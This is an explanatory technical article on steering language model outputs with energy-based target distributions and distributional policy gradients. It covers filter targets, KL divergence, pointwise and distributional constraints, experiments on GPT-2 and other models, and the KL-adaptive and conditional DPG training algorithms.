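# Distributional policy gradients and energy-based models for steering language model outputs toward constraints

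## What does it mean to steer a language model toward a target distribution?

Steering a language model means changing which texts it tends to produce. Distributional methods start by defining a target distribution, which gives the desired probability of every possible text. The next step is to produce texts with those probabilities, either by using a sampling algorithm or by training a model to match them. The target typically combines an existing language model, whose grasp of the language is worth keeping, with a requirement that the model does not reliably meet, such as writing programs that compile. Distributional policy gradients are the main family of algorithms for training a model to match such a target.

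### Texts and tokens

The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) define a language model as simply a probability distribution over strings. Every finite string has a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1.

Nobody can store such a list, so in practice models generate text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps fifty thousand. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A program samples one token, appends it and calls the function again, until it samples a special end token.

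Multiplication connects the two definitions, since the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token, each given the tokens before it. In a toy model from the lecture notes, "The" opens a text with probability 0.04, "best" follows it with probability 0.13, and the text then ends with probability 0.22. The text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Working one token at a time is attractive because the probabilities at each step only need to sum to 1 over the vocabulary, not over the infinite set of texts.

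### Why compilability belongs to the finished text

Many of the properties people care about depend on several tokens together. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. A half-written function has converted its input to a number called `num` and ends at `parseInt(num`. The code model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which looks natural but fails to compile, because `parseInt` expects a string and an earlier line made `num` a number. The same tokens would have been fine if that line had made `num` a string. With `num` as a number, continuing with `.toString()` leads to a valid program. In the paper's tests, type errors accounted for about 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, and syntax errors for about 6%.

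A checker is a function b that returns 1 if a text satisfies the requirement and 0 if it does not. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, built theirs from a function in Python's standard library. According to the Python documentation's *codeop* page, that function returns a code object for valid code, raises an error for code with a mistake in it, and returns an empty result for incomplete text that could still become valid. The checker returns 1 only in the first case. A prefix may therefore already contain a mistake that no continuation can fix, and any prefix that doesn't can still be made invalid by the text that follows.

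Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next token, and the model learns properties such as whether code compiles only indirectly. Korbak and colleagues started with a model trained on several hundred thousand Python functions, all of which compiled, but only 56% of the functions it generated compiled.

### Writing down the target

Write a(x) for the probability of a text x under the base model, the language model before any steering. The simplest way to combine it with the checker is to multiply:

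P(x) = a(x) b(x)

Texts that pass the checker keep their old probability, and texts that fail get zero. The resulting scores sum to less than 1, so they are no longer a probability distribution. They are an energy-based model (EBM), which *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) defines as any function that gives every text a non-negative score, whether or not the scores sum to 1. The name comes from physicists, who customarily write such a score as exp(−E(x)) and call E the energy. Low energy means high probability, and a text that fails the checker has infinite energy.

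To turn scores into probabilities, one divides by their sum:

Z = Σ P(x), and p(x) = P(x) / Z

The sum Z over all texts is the partition function, and p is the target distribution. When P is the base model times a yes-or-no checker, p is the filter target. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this target as the generator conditioned on being correct, which is perhaps the easiest way to think of it.

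A world with only four possible programs makes this concrete. Programs A and B compile; C and D do not.

| Program | Base model a(x) | Checker b(x) | Score P(x) | Target p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here Z = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5, which is just the share of the base model's output that compiles. That holds for any yes-or-no checker, and it is why the 56% pass rate of the Python model is also its partition function, Z = 0.56. It makes Z much less forbidding than it looks. For energy functions in general, the lecture notes warn, the sum may be infinite, and no general-purpose algorithm computes it. For a filter target it cannot exceed 1, and one can estimate it by drawing texts from the base model and counting how many pass. (When a model answers prompts, a, p and Z all depend on the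 prompt, and an easy question may have a Z near 1 while a hard one has a Z near 0.)

In the last column of the table, A is still four times as likely as B, as it was under the base model. Preserving this ratio matters more than the zeros. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) chooses the same target for mathematical proofs because it removes the incorrect answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

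Compare what happens without a stated target. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the parameters of an already trained model, and reinforcement learning is a common way to do it. The designer supplies a reward, a number for each finished text, and the algorithm changes the model so that its average reward goes up. Suppose the checker itself is the reward. Then the filter target earns a perfect average of 1, but so does a model that produces A every time, or B every time. The reward does not distinguish between them, and whichever one training happens to reach is the one the user gets. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, the work that introduced the distributional policy gradient, call this view "RL-as-optimization" and set against it "RL-as-sampling", where the aim is to reproduce a given distribution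 as closely as possible. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "distributional reinforcement learning" usually means something different, namely modelling the whole distribution of returns an agent might collect, not only their average.)

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

"As closely as possible" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. From p to a it is

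KL(p‖a) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / a(x) )

To calculate the divergence, we draw texts from the first distribution, divide each text's probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

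For the four programs,

KL(p‖a) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

Both ratios equal 2 because filtering multiplies every surviving probability by the same factor, 1/Z. The distance from a filter target to its base model is therefore always −log Z, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats here and about 0.58 nats for the Python model with Z = 0.56. Of all distributions that always compile, the filter target is provably the closest to the base model by this measure. A model that produces only A also compiles every time, but it lies log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats from the base model.

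KL divergence is not symmetric, so its two directions penalize different errors. Let p be the target distribution and π the model being trained, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning (hence "policy gradient"). The forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over texts from the target, so it is large when π misses something the target contains. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over texts from the trained model, so it is large when π produces something the target excludes or makes rare.

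Two imperfect models show the difference. The first produces only A. Its reverse KL is only log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces B. The second produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04, so it has the right balance between A and B, but its output fails to compile one time in ten. Its forward KL is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats, and its reverse KL is infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues use the standard labels "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. In practice, a neural language model gives almost any text some probability, so its reverse KL against a strict filter target is infinite however rarely it fails. Methods that minimise a reverse KL therefore have to soften the target first.

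Khalifa and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues also report KL(π‖a), the distance between the trained model and the model it started from, and they call it a reverse KL too. Calling it "KL to the base model" helps avoid confusion with the two divergences to the target, which are different quantities. A low value is not by itself a sign of success, because a copy of the base model with no further training scores zero even though half of its outputs fail to compile.

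### Two separate decisions

Choosing p is separate from finding a way to sample from p, or from something near it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the first modelling and the second inference, and they point out that each can go wrong on its own. The checker for the Python model checks syntax without running the code, so the target includes functions that compile but compute the wrong answer. A perfect sampler would produce these functions at exactly the rate p specifies. This is a modelling fault, which a better training algorithm cannot fix. The model that produces only A has an inference fault, because its target is correct but the approximation leaves out a fifth of it. When a result is disappointing, an explicit p at least makes it possible to tell whether the target or the algorithm is at fault, which is much harder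 with only a reward and a trained model.

The most obvious way to sample from the filter target is to draw from the base model and discard whatever fails. This gives exact samples but takes an average of 1/Z draws for each text kept. That is only two draws for the four programs, but ten thousand if one text in ten thousand passes. Korbak and colleagues also note that filtering poorly suits interactive code completion, because the checker can't run until the model has finished the text, and the user is waiting for the next few tokens.

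A model that generates from p directly, one token at a time, would be better. Such a model always exists in principle, because any distribution over texts can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, as the lecture notes prove. But these probabilities are hard to compute. Suppose that programs A and C begin with the same token, and B and D with a different one. The base model opens with the first of these tokens 70% of the time. Under the target, this should rise to 80%, because four sevenths of the programs the base model writes after that token compile, compared with one third after the other. So getting even the first token right requires knowing how often programs that begin with each possible token compile. Dai and Du show that, in general, the exact next-token probabilities require a sum over all possible continuations of the text. Estimating Z takes one round of counting,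 but correcting the next-token probabilities requires a new estimate for every prefix and every candidate token.

Training algorithms are needed because we can write down the target distribution p but cannot easily generate text from it. We can easily compute how much more probable one text is than another under p, because the normalising constant Z cancels from the ratio. A distributional policy gradient uses relative scores like these to adjust an ordinary token-by-token model π until it approximates p. Dai and Du describe this kind of fine-tuning as amortisation, because the search is done during training instead of for each new request.

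A good π may not be attainable. Parshakova and colleagues mention cryptographic filters as the extreme case. For example, a checker might accept a text only if its cryptographic hash, a short, random-looking string computed from the text, begins with a long run of zeros. The check is fast and the target is well defined, but the first half of such a text gives no hint of how to finish it.

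## What kinds of constraint can an energy function express?

A checker covers any requirement that a text meets or fails by itself, such as that a program compiles, a review is positive, or the word "Paris" appears. Other requirements apply to the whole population of outputs. For example, no single biography can meet or fail the requirement that half of the biographies a model writes be about women. Khalifa and colleagues call the first kind pointwise constraints and the second kind distributional constraints. For both, their target is the distribution with the smallest KL divergence to the base model among all those that satisfy the constraint. This generalises E. T. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle, which is to pick the least specific distribution compatible with the known facts.

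### What a checker costs

For a pointwise constraint, the rule leads to the filter target, and the proof is short. Let q be any distribution that gives no probability to failing texts. On every passing text p(x) = a(x)/Z, so a(x) = Z p(x), and therefore

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / (Z p(x)) ) = KL(q‖p) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p) is zero only when q equals p, so p is the unique closest distribution to the base model among those that always pass. For the model that produces only program A, the divergence of 0.92 nats from the base model is the sum of the unavoidable 0.69 from −log Z and the 0.22 from KL(q‖p) (the figures are rounded).

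The minimum KL divergence from the original model needed to satisfy a constraint is thus −log Z, where Z is the original model's pass rate. It is 0.58 nats for the Python model, which has a pass rate of 56%, and 5.1 nats when only 0.6% of outputs pass. Each halving of the pass rate adds only 0.69 nats but doubles the average number of draws that filtering needs to find a passing output. That number is 1/Z, or 167 at a pass rate of 0.6%, so a constraint that requires only a small divergence can still take a very large amount of sampling to satisfy by filtering.

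The identity also helps interpret results. Suppose the minimum KL to the base model for a model that always passes is 5.1 nats. If a trained model always passes with a KL of 8 nats, the extra 2.9 nats are exactly its reverse KL to the target. If its KL to the base model is below 5.1 nats, it must sometimes fail.

### Fixing a share

For a distributional constraint, we need a feature φ(x), a number attached to each text, such as 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. The constraint is that the average of φ under the target equals some chosen value μ. To minimise KL(q‖a) under this condition, introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ for the average and set the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero. The result is log(q(x)/a(x)) = λφ(x) + constant, so the target is proportional to

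P(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x))

With several features the exponent becomes the sum Σ λᵢφᵢ(x). The argument used for the filter target confirms that this is the minimum. For any q with the right average,

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + λμ − log Z

and the last two terms are again the same for every q. Their sum is the least possible cost.

Suppose 10% of the base model's texts have the feature and 50% should. Multiplying the weight of texts with the feature by 9 raises their total weight from 0.1 to 0.9, which equals the total weight of texts without it. So exp(λ) = 9, λ = log 9 ≈ 2.20 and Z = 1.8. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.5 × 2.20 − log 1.8 ≈ 0.51 nats. Requiring the feature in every text would raise it to log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, more than four times as much.

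As the desired share approaches 100%, λ grows without limit and the weight of texts without the feature approaches zero, so the filter target is a limiting case of the exponential form. Khalifa and colleagues use this for mixed requirements, for example that every biography be about an athlete and half of them about women. They let the λ of the strict requirement grow very large but cap it at a finite value. They also show that a designer can add constraints in stages. Moving to the closest distribution that satisfies the old constraints, and from there to the closest that satisfies both old and new, gives the same target as imposing them all at once.

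The multiplier is the same for every text with the feature, so balancing the population as a whole does not balance each profession. With the same factor of 9, women's share of biographies rises from 2% in the base model to about 16% in one profession, and from 20% to about 69% in another. Balancing every profession requires a separate feature for each.

### Fitting the multipliers

With one yes-or-no feature of known frequency, λ has a formula. With several overlapping features it generally has none, and Khalifa and colleagues fit the multipliers numerically. They draw a batch of texts from the base model (20,000 in their experiments), give text j the weight wⱼ = exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)), and estimate the average of the features under the target as

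Σ wⱼ φ(xⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Gradient descent then adjusts λ until this estimate agrees with the desired averages. The estimate uses self-normalised importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to learn about another and divides by the sum of the weights, so Z need not be known. Because the weights are a simple function of λ, the same batch of samples can be reused for every λ the search tries. In the example above, 1,000 draws contain about 100 texts with the feature. With a weight of 9 each, these have a total weight of about 900, the same as the other 900 texts combined.

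The method needs examples to reweight. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 texts will probably be absent from a batch of 20,000, and then no multiplier can raise its share. The stopping rule can also make the target inaccurate before training begins. Khalifa and colleagues stop once the squared error falls below 0.01, which for a single share allows an error of 10 percentage points, so a search that starts at 7% with a goal of 50% may stop at 40%.

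### Earlier uses of the same form

The exponential form was originally used to learn from scarce data. In *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) multiplied an ordinary language model by exp(λ·φ(x)), where the features φ specify properties of the whole sequence that might matter. They chose λ so that the average features matched those of the training data, which is also the choice that makes the training data most probable. They tested this on strings of 30 binary digits that all contained a certain motif, a fixed substring that occurs in about 0.1% to 1% of random strings. Some features detected the motif or something related to it, and others were decoys. The team then trained a new model on samples from the energy-based model so that it could generate strings directly.

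In a follow-up with similar strings, Parshakova and colleagues found that with 500 training strings, the new model's cross-entropy on test data (a measure of how poorly it predicts the data) was about 24% lower than the original model's, and it produced the motif about 225 times as often. With 20,000 training strings, the original model learned the motif by itself, and the new model no longer had an advantage.

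The energy can also be learned from data, without a designer choosing features by hand. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin et al., 2020) uses the target a(x)exp(−E(x)), where E is a neural network that reads a whole passage and is trained to distinguish human text from the base model's text. An ideal classifier would recover the ratio of a passage's probability under human text to its probability under the base model, and multiplying a(x) by that ratio gives the distribution of human text. On news articles, the combined model lowered perplexity (roughly, the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step) from 17.6 to 14.6, while an ordinary model with more parameters reached 15.7. Human judges preferred the combined model's continuations to the base model's for 56% of the passages.

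Deng and colleagues generated text by drawing 10,000 continuations from the base model and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(−E). The energy can only reweight what the base model produces, and they warn that the search becomes hopelessly inefficient if the base model is poor. Every target in this section has the same limitation, since each is the base model's distribution multiplied by another factor.

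### The experiments with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues used the form for control by letting the designer choose the averages. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI released in 2019, toward each target with a distributional policy gradient.

Seventeen experiments tested pointwise constraints. Nine required a single word, ranging from "US", which appears in 7 of 1,000 texts from the base model, to "amusing", which appears in 6 of 100,000. The minimum KL divergence from the base model needed to always satisfy these constraints therefore ranged from 5.0 to 9.7 nats. Four experiments required a word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to assign the text a particular label, such as "very positive". The comparison included reinforcement learning with the constraint checker as the reward, with P(x) as the reward, and with a penalty on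 KL divergence from the base model.

Plain reinforcement learning soon satisfied the constraints with texts such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Maximising P(x) produced a single fluent sentence repeatedly. In the "very positive" experiment, all 10,000 samples were a message thanking the reader for supporting community journalism. With the KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the samples in that experiment, but the penalised method lost this much variety in only five of the seventeen experiments. The distributional method kept the most variety and came closest to the target, but it satisfied the constraints slightly less often than the penalised method and had not reached 100% when training stopped.

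To test whether the algorithm was at fault, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on about 4,100 of them with standard supervised training. When the model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. They take this as a sign that such constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the base model. They may be right, but a model would start to memorise such a small training set early whatever the constraint.

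The experiments on distributional constraints started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. This model wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Raising that share to 50% requires weighting biographies of women about 12.5 times more heavily and a KL divergence of at least 0.65 nats from the fine-tuned model, far less than any of the single-word constraints requires. After training, the share was 36.7%. The loose stopping rule could account for much of the gap from 50%, though not all of it.

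In a second experiment, they set target shares for four groups of biographies at once. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, both against a goal of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both against a goal of 10%. The goals add up to 100%, so they implicitly require every biography to belong to one of the four groups, unless some biographies count in two. At least 58% of the base model's biographies belonged to none of the groups.

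Four more experiments required a single topic in every biography and women in half of them.

| Required topic | On topic before | Least cost of the topic alone (nats) | On topic after | Women after (goal 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 1.7 | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 2.2 | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 2.3 | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 4.4 | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The trained model fell further short on topics that were rarer to begin with. Khalifa and colleagues say both constraints reached the desired levels, which overstates the result for the share of women. Still, one training run brought the model much closer to meeting two different kinds of constraint.

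These shares are only as meaningful as the features used to measure them. The gender feature counted pronouns, and the topic features relied on word lists that put "student" and "historian" under science and "queen" and "king" under business. One sampled biography introduces an American actress and beauty pageant contestant, then refers to her as "he". The energy function specifies the constraint on φ exactly, but φ may only roughly capture what the designer intended.

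### Why a reward on single texts is not enough

The comparison with reinforcement learning stopped at the pointwise constraints, because a distributional constraint supplies no obvious reward. Suppose a biography of a woman earns r₁ and any other biography earns r₀. If a share s of the output is about women, the average reward is

s r₁ + (1 − s) r₀

This is a straight line in s. If r₁ is larger, the best share is 100%, and if the two rewards are equal, all shares are equally good. No choice of r₁ and r₀ makes 50% the only best share. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, conclude that distributional constraints "cannot be defined" in reward maximisation, where each reward is assigned to a single sequence.

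With a KL penalty, a reward on single texts can produce a balanced population. Korbak and colleagues prove in the same paper that reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight β has a target distribution proportional to a(x)exp(r(x)/β), which is the target derived above when r(x) = βλφ(x). But somebody must first calculate λ from the base model's frequencies. The reward contains λ rather than the desired share, so a reward tuned to raise a share from 10% to 50% would raise it to 69% in a base model that starts at 20%.

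### Rewards that depend on the group

Another solution is to make the reward for a text depend on what else the model produces. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that if the whole group is scored by how well its mix matches the desired one, every answer has the same score, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing. Each answer needs its own score, based on whether its category is too rare or too common in the group.

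*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, Meta, September 2026) derives such rewards from several measures of the distance between the desired and observed mixes. If t is the desired share of a category and f is its observed share in the group, the squared distance gives the reward t − f, the forward KL gives t/f − 1, and the reverse KL gives log t − log f. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of 16 solutions contains eight in English and one in Hindi. Under the squared distance, each English solution earns −0.3 and the Hindi one earns about +0.14. Under the forward KL, they earn −0.6 and +2.2, so the rare category is rewarded much more strongly. Training combines this reward with one for correctness.

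Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on two sets of mathematics problems with solutions in five natural languages, and on programming problems with solutions in five programming languages. One goal was to split the output evenly among all five languages. The other was to exclude two languages, including the model's default, and split the output evenly among the other three. Because almost all of the original model's solutions were in English or Python, they first fine-tuned it on solutions in all five languages.

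| Problems | Where training for correctness alone concentrated | Accuracy with correctness alone | Accuracy with shares as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Chinese | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Spanish | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Python | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

With the group rewards, the output came close to both goals. The even split is weaker evidence, because the preliminary fine-tuning had already produced nearly equal shares and the rewards only had to preserve them, though training for correctness alone destroyed them, as the table shows. The uneven goal required the shares to change. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the remaining error for that goal by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that runs from 0 to 0.69 nats. The rewards from the reverse KL left an error of about 0.006 nats on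 all three sets of problems, and those from the squared distance left between 0.02 and 0.09. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Some loss is expected when the goal moves a model away from the languages it handles best.

Arabi and colleagues had similar success with a reward based on the squared distance. When told to answer "Heads" 0.5% of the time, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave that answer a probability of 68% before training and 4% afterwards. When prompts stated the results of opinion surveys or the contents of an urn, training reduced the sampling error by 80% to 92%.

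So an energy-based target is not the only way to fix the share of outputs that have a given property. The narrower claim by Korbak and colleagues still holds, because it concerned rewards for single sequences, and the new rewards depend on the model's other outputs. The new rewards also start from an explicit target and divergence, and the method is in substance distribution matching done with reinforcement learning.

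The two approaches still differ in what they specify. The target in MaD-RL is a distribution over a handful of categories, so a model could match it perfectly while writing every Hindi solution in the same stock phrases. An energy-based target assigns a probability to every text, so it also requires the texts within each category to be distributed as they were in the base model. Group rewards also have a practical weakness, because if a category disappears from the group, no sample from it remains to be rewarded. In some of the MaD-RL runs, a category that should have had a substantial share fell below 2% of the output.

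The gap narrows when training includes a KL penalty, as MaD-RL's does. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) studies goals that depend only on the distribution of final answers, combined with such a penalty. It proves that the best policy is the reference model, from which the penalty measures divergence, with each text reweighted by a factor that depends only on its answer. This is again an energy-based model, although it didn't have to be specified in advance.

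## How does a distributional policy gradient train a model?

A distributional policy gradient trains the model π by gradient descent on the forward KL, KL(p‖π), where p is the target distribution. Since drawing texts from p takes a lot of computation, the algorithm draws them from a model that can generate them easily and weights each one to correct for the difference between that model's distribution and p.

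### From the divergence to an update

Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π(x)

Training changes only π, so the first sum is a constant. Write θ for the parameters of π and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, which is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. To reduce the divergence, θ should move in the direction

−∇KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) ∇log π(x)

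A step along ∇log π(x) makes the text x more probable. The best overall step is the average of these steps, weighted by each text's target probability.

With a supply of texts from p, this would be standard supervised training: draw texts and make them more probable. Parshakova and colleagues call this distillation, and it works when filtering is cheap enough to provide the texts. For other cases they turn to importance sampling. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(x) changes nothing in the sum:

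Σ p(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ π(x) · (p(x)/π(x)) · ∇log π(x)

But the right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from π, each with weight p(x)/π(x). A text that π produces half as often as it should has a weight of 2, which makes up for its rarity in the sample. The same rearrangement works with any other model q, known as the proposal, as long as q gives some probability to every text that p does. Writing p as P/Z and E_q for the average over texts drawn from q, the direction becomes

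(1/Z) E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x) ]

Every quantity inside the brackets is easy to compute. For a filter target, computing P(x) = a(x)b(x) takes one evaluation of the base model and one run of the checker. The checker doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a program such as a compiler. The factor 1/Z is the same for every text, so it only rescales the step and can be folded into the learning rate.

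REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, has almost the same update, R(x)∇log π(x), where R(x) is the reward. Putting P(x)/π(x) in place of R(x) gives the distributional version. It is only a pseudo-reward, though, because there is no point in trying to maximise it. Its average under π is

Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σ P(x) = Z

for every model that covers the target, good or bad. Korbak and colleagues trace the difference to a second term in the gradient of the average, which appears because P/π itself changes when π does. Here the second term exactly cancels the first. A distributional policy gradient uses the first term alone, and so it descends the forward KL instead of climbing an average reward.

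### One update on the four programs

Suppose that partway through training on the four programs, the model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The target is still 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The table also shows the weights after subtracting 1, which doesn't change the average update, for a reason given under baselines below.

| Program | Target p | Model π | Weight p/π | p/π − 1 | Times frequency π |
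|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

The model produces B at half its proper share, and each sample of B raises B's probability three times as strongly as a sample of A raises A's. The probabilities of the two programs that fail go down. The weights average zero over the model's output.

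But B turns up in only one sample in ten, so the total push depends on weight times frequency, which equals p − π. Suppose the model consists of four adjustable scores, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores (the last layer of a language model treats tokens the same way). One average update with a learning rate of 1 then adds p − π to each score. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.08. The share that compiles rises from 70% to 77%, and the forward KL falls from 0.37 to 0.28 nats.

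B has hardly moved, and A is now 6.6 times as likely as B, which is further from the correct ratio of 4 than before. Later updates correct this, because A's push shrinks as A approaches 0.8, while B's stays at nearly 0.1 until B's probability grows. If B overshot to 0.4, its weight would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training would push it down even though it compiles. All the pushes reach zero only when π equals p.

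### The KL-adaptive algorithm

When Parshakova and colleagues sampled from π itself, training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution changed with every update. They switched to a separate proposal q and replaced it with the current π only when π predicted held-out data better. Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data from their targets, so they compared estimated divergences instead. Their version, KL-adaptive DPG, runs as follows:

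1. Start with π and q as copies of the base model.
2. Draw a batch of texts from q.
3. For each text x, compute the weight P(x)/q(x) and change θ by the learning rate times (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x).
4. From the same texts, estimate Z, KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
5. If π is now closer to p than q is, make q a copy of π. Go back to step 2.

In the opening rounds, when q = a, the weight P/q for a filter target is a(x)b(x)/a(x) = b(x), which is 1 for texts that pass the filter and 0 for texts that fail. This amounts to generating texts from the base model, discarding the failures and training on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that if all the samples come from the base model, the method reduces to exactly this procedure, known as rejection sampling fine-tuning.

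The difference appears once q has moved. The new q passes the checker more often, so fewer samples are wasted, but it also changes how likely passing texts are relative to one another. The weight of a passing text is now a(x)/q(x), which is low for texts that q overproduces and high for those it underproduces. Repeating the generate-and-filter cycle on the latest model without weights would carry each round's distortions into the next.

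Step 4 uses importance sampling twice more. Since Z = Σ P(x) = E_q[P(x)/q(x)], the average weight in the batch is an estimate of Z. Khalifa and colleagues keep a running average over all batches, which is legitimate because Z never changes and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The divergence follows from substituting P/Z for p:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) log( P(x)/π(x) ) ]

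For KL(p‖q), put q in place of π inside the logarithm.

As an example of the test, suppose q is still the base model of the four programs, and a batch of ten texts contains four copies of A, one of B, three of C and two of D. Five texts have weight 1, so the estimate of Z is 0.5. For the model in the table above, log(P/π) is log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 for A and log(0.1/0.1) = 0 for B. The weighted average over the ten texts is −0.16, and dividing by 0.5 gives −0.32. Adding −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 gives an estimated divergence from the target of 0.37 nats. For q the logarithms are all zero, so the estimate is 0.69 nats. The trained model is closer to the target, so it becomes the new proposal.

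Khalifa and colleagues tested how much the replacement step helps by training models to include the word "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", which occur in roughly one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. They trained with three random seeds per word, for 10,000 updates each. Without the replacement step, q stayed fixed at the base model and training converged much more slowly, and the gap was wider for rarer words. Comparing π and q by their total variation distance from p, which for π is half the sum of |p(x) − π(x)|, worked about as well as comparing them by KL.

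In an earlier experiment on 30-digit binary strings, Parshakova and colleagues could sample directly from p as well as weight samples from q. Across five training set sizes, the cross-entropy after distributional policy gradients was within 2% of the cross-entropy after distillation, and the required motif appeared slightly more often. So almost nothing was lost by weighting samples there, but short binary strings are an easy case.

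### A different Z for every prompt

When a model answers prompts, each prompt c has its own partition function Z_c, and the learning rate cannot absorb a factor that changes from prompt to prompt. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the method to this case. Their conditional DPG (CDPG) minimises the forward KL averaged over prompts, and its weights are

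P_c(x) / ( Z_c π(x|c) )

In each round, the algorithm samples a batch of prompts, then samples several texts from π for each prompt. It estimates Z_c by averaging P_c(x)/π(x|c) over the prompt's texts. It then adds a tiny constant to this estimate, to avoid division by zero when none of the texts pass, and divides each text's weight by the sum.

Using one constant Z for all prompts would multiply each prompt's contribution by Z_c/Z. A prompt on which the base model passes 90% of the time would count 90 times as much as one on which it passes 1% of the time. The resulting gradient would be a biased estimate of the intended one. A model flexible enough to match every target would still have the same optimum, but a small model with limited training would learn mostly from the prompts that needed the least correction.

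Korbak and colleagues tested this on English-to-French translation, requiring number words to become digits, so that "two" turns into "2" and not "deux". The base model, T5-small, met the requirement in 0.6% of cases. CDPG raised that to about 70% and almost halved the average divergence from the targets. The version with a constant Z did far worse.

Estimating Z_c from a few texts is still crude. At a pass rate of 0.6%, a group of 16 texts contains no passing text about 91% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to that round. If exactly one of the 16 passes, its ratio P_c/π cancels against the estimate of Z_c, so its weight is 16 regardless of the true value. Kruszewski and colleagues note that, for a yes-or-no checker, Z_c can also be estimated from the pass rate of samples from the base model.

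### Why the weights are noisy

The most obvious source of noise is a constraint that few texts satisfy. When the samples come from the base model, p(x)/a(x) is 1/Z for passing texts and 0 for all others. These weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/Z − 1. The variance is 1 for the four programs, but 999 for a word that occurs in one text in a thousand. A batch of 256 texts will contain no example of such a word 77% of the time, and the rest will contain at least one, each with a weight of 1,000.

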